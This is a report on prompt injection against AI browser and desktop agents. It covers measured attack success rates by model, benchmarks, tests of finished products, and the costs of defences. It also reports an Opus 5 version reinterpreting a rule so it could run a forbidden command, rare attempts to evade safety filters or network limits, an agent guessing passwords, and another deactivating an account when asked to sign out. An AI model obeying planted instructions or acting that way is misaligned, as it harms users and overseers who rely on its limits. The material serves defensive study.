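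On some pages, attackers have planted instructions for the agent, which is known as prompt injection. The agent reads the page as part of its input, so it may follow these instructions as though the user had written them. Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could contain such instructions, and that a browser agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit.

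Anthropic tested its models against planted instructions in 129 browser environments that the models had never seen in training. An attacker made ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. These are the July 2026 results for models that reasoned before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts | Environments with any success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
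| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time on average, or about 48 times in 1,290 attempts. All of the successes came from 11 of the 129 environments, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time. An attacker who can identify those 11 environments has no reason to use the others.

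Repeated attempts also raise the risk. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can understate the risk, because a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. Anthropic therefore lets attackers refine their attempts in some of its tests. Real attackers usually get fewer tries and don't know exactly how the agent is set up.

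Some companies' models are much more vulnerable to attack than others. The security firm Gray Swan worked with several developers and government institutes to build a benchmark of attacks on coding, desktop and tool-using agents. Given up to 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported these figures and tested its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' services may have had some. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

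Tests of finished products have been less encouraging. Researchers found four of seven AI browsers vulnerable to attacks that extract personal data (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*). The security firm LayerX got all six of the tools it tested to leak data, and most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). These tests measured whether an attack could work at all, so they don't contradict a low average success rate for attacks.

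### What the defences cost and achieve

An agent can ask the user to confirm before it pays, deletes or sends anything, which matters most for actions it can't undo. Each request interrupts the user, and a user who sees many may start approving them without reading. ST-WebAgentBench shows that agents often fail to ask even when they have been given the rule that requires it. Its simulated user approves every request, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm confirmation prevents. Levy and colleagues recommend making consent a separate action and having software check each proposed step against the rules.

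Asking the user to confirm an action also relies on the agent describing that action accurately. If the agent has misread the delivery date, it may ask, "Shall I order this lamp for Friday?" and the user may approve a lamp that arrives on Monday.

Restricting which sites and tabs an agent can use limits what a successful attack can reach. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Експерти виявили небезпечну проблему в браузерах зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) summarises a study of seven AI browsers in which those with the widest access raised the most concern. However, a restricted agent can't compare prices at a shop outside its list, and a permitted site could still contain hostile text, for example in a customer review.

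Software needs to enforce these limits, because an agent may justify an exception to a written rule. In Anthropic's internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a website with a command that its instructions had ruled out. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the rule and then interpreted it in a way that allowed the command. Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored.

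Developers can also make the model itself more resistant, and a single release can make a large difference, as in the drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Greater general ability isn't enough, since Mythos 5 was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Added caution can make an agent less useful. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls, the models also made fewer harmless calls or wrote worse answers. *Beyond Task Completion* reports better results from a mixed approach. Training with examples of handling risks during a task, but no refusals, raised the agent's score on ordinary desktop tasks from 49.0% to 53.2%.

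In Anthropic's browser test, one safeguard outside the model inspects incoming content for planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. Together they cut the rate of successful attacks against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. In Anthropic's desktop tests, where only the check on incoming content was active, the rate fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%. Such filters can also block legitimate work. One wrongly stopped an earlier version of Opus 5 during a coding task.

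No attack got past both checks against Opus 5 in 129 environments, but attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar environments. The Decoder contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Small rates matter because many agents can read the same public page. A page whose attack works 1% of the time would compromise about 100 of every 10,000 agents that read it.

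### How much of the problem comes from unfamiliar pages?

Much of the risk would remain even on pages the agent knows well. Gupta and colleagues found that models acted on requests they had refused in chat, even with no web page involved, so the change from talking to acting was enough to weaken their refusals. An attacker can also plant instructions for the agent to read in a review on a familiar shopping site. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether new pages make an agent more vulnerable, because all 129 environments were new. But Sonnet 5's 0.93% attack success rate shows that resistance can extend to pages absent from training.

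WebSP-Eval gives a rough estimate of how much an unfamiliar layout lowers an agent's success rate. Giving agents directions to the right settings page raised average success across the eight models from 52% to 57%. The other 43% of attempts failed even with directions. However, the directions don't explain an unusual switch or a hidden save button, so the full effect of an unfamiliar page is probably larger than five points.

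Unfamiliar pages are likely to weaken an agent's caution most when that caution depends on knowing what a button does. An agent can follow the rule "ask before deleting an account" only if it recognises the button that would delete one. When Ramesh and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of Pinterest, it deactivated the account instead. An unexpected page on a familiar service can be risky too. An early version of Opus 5 started guessing passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.
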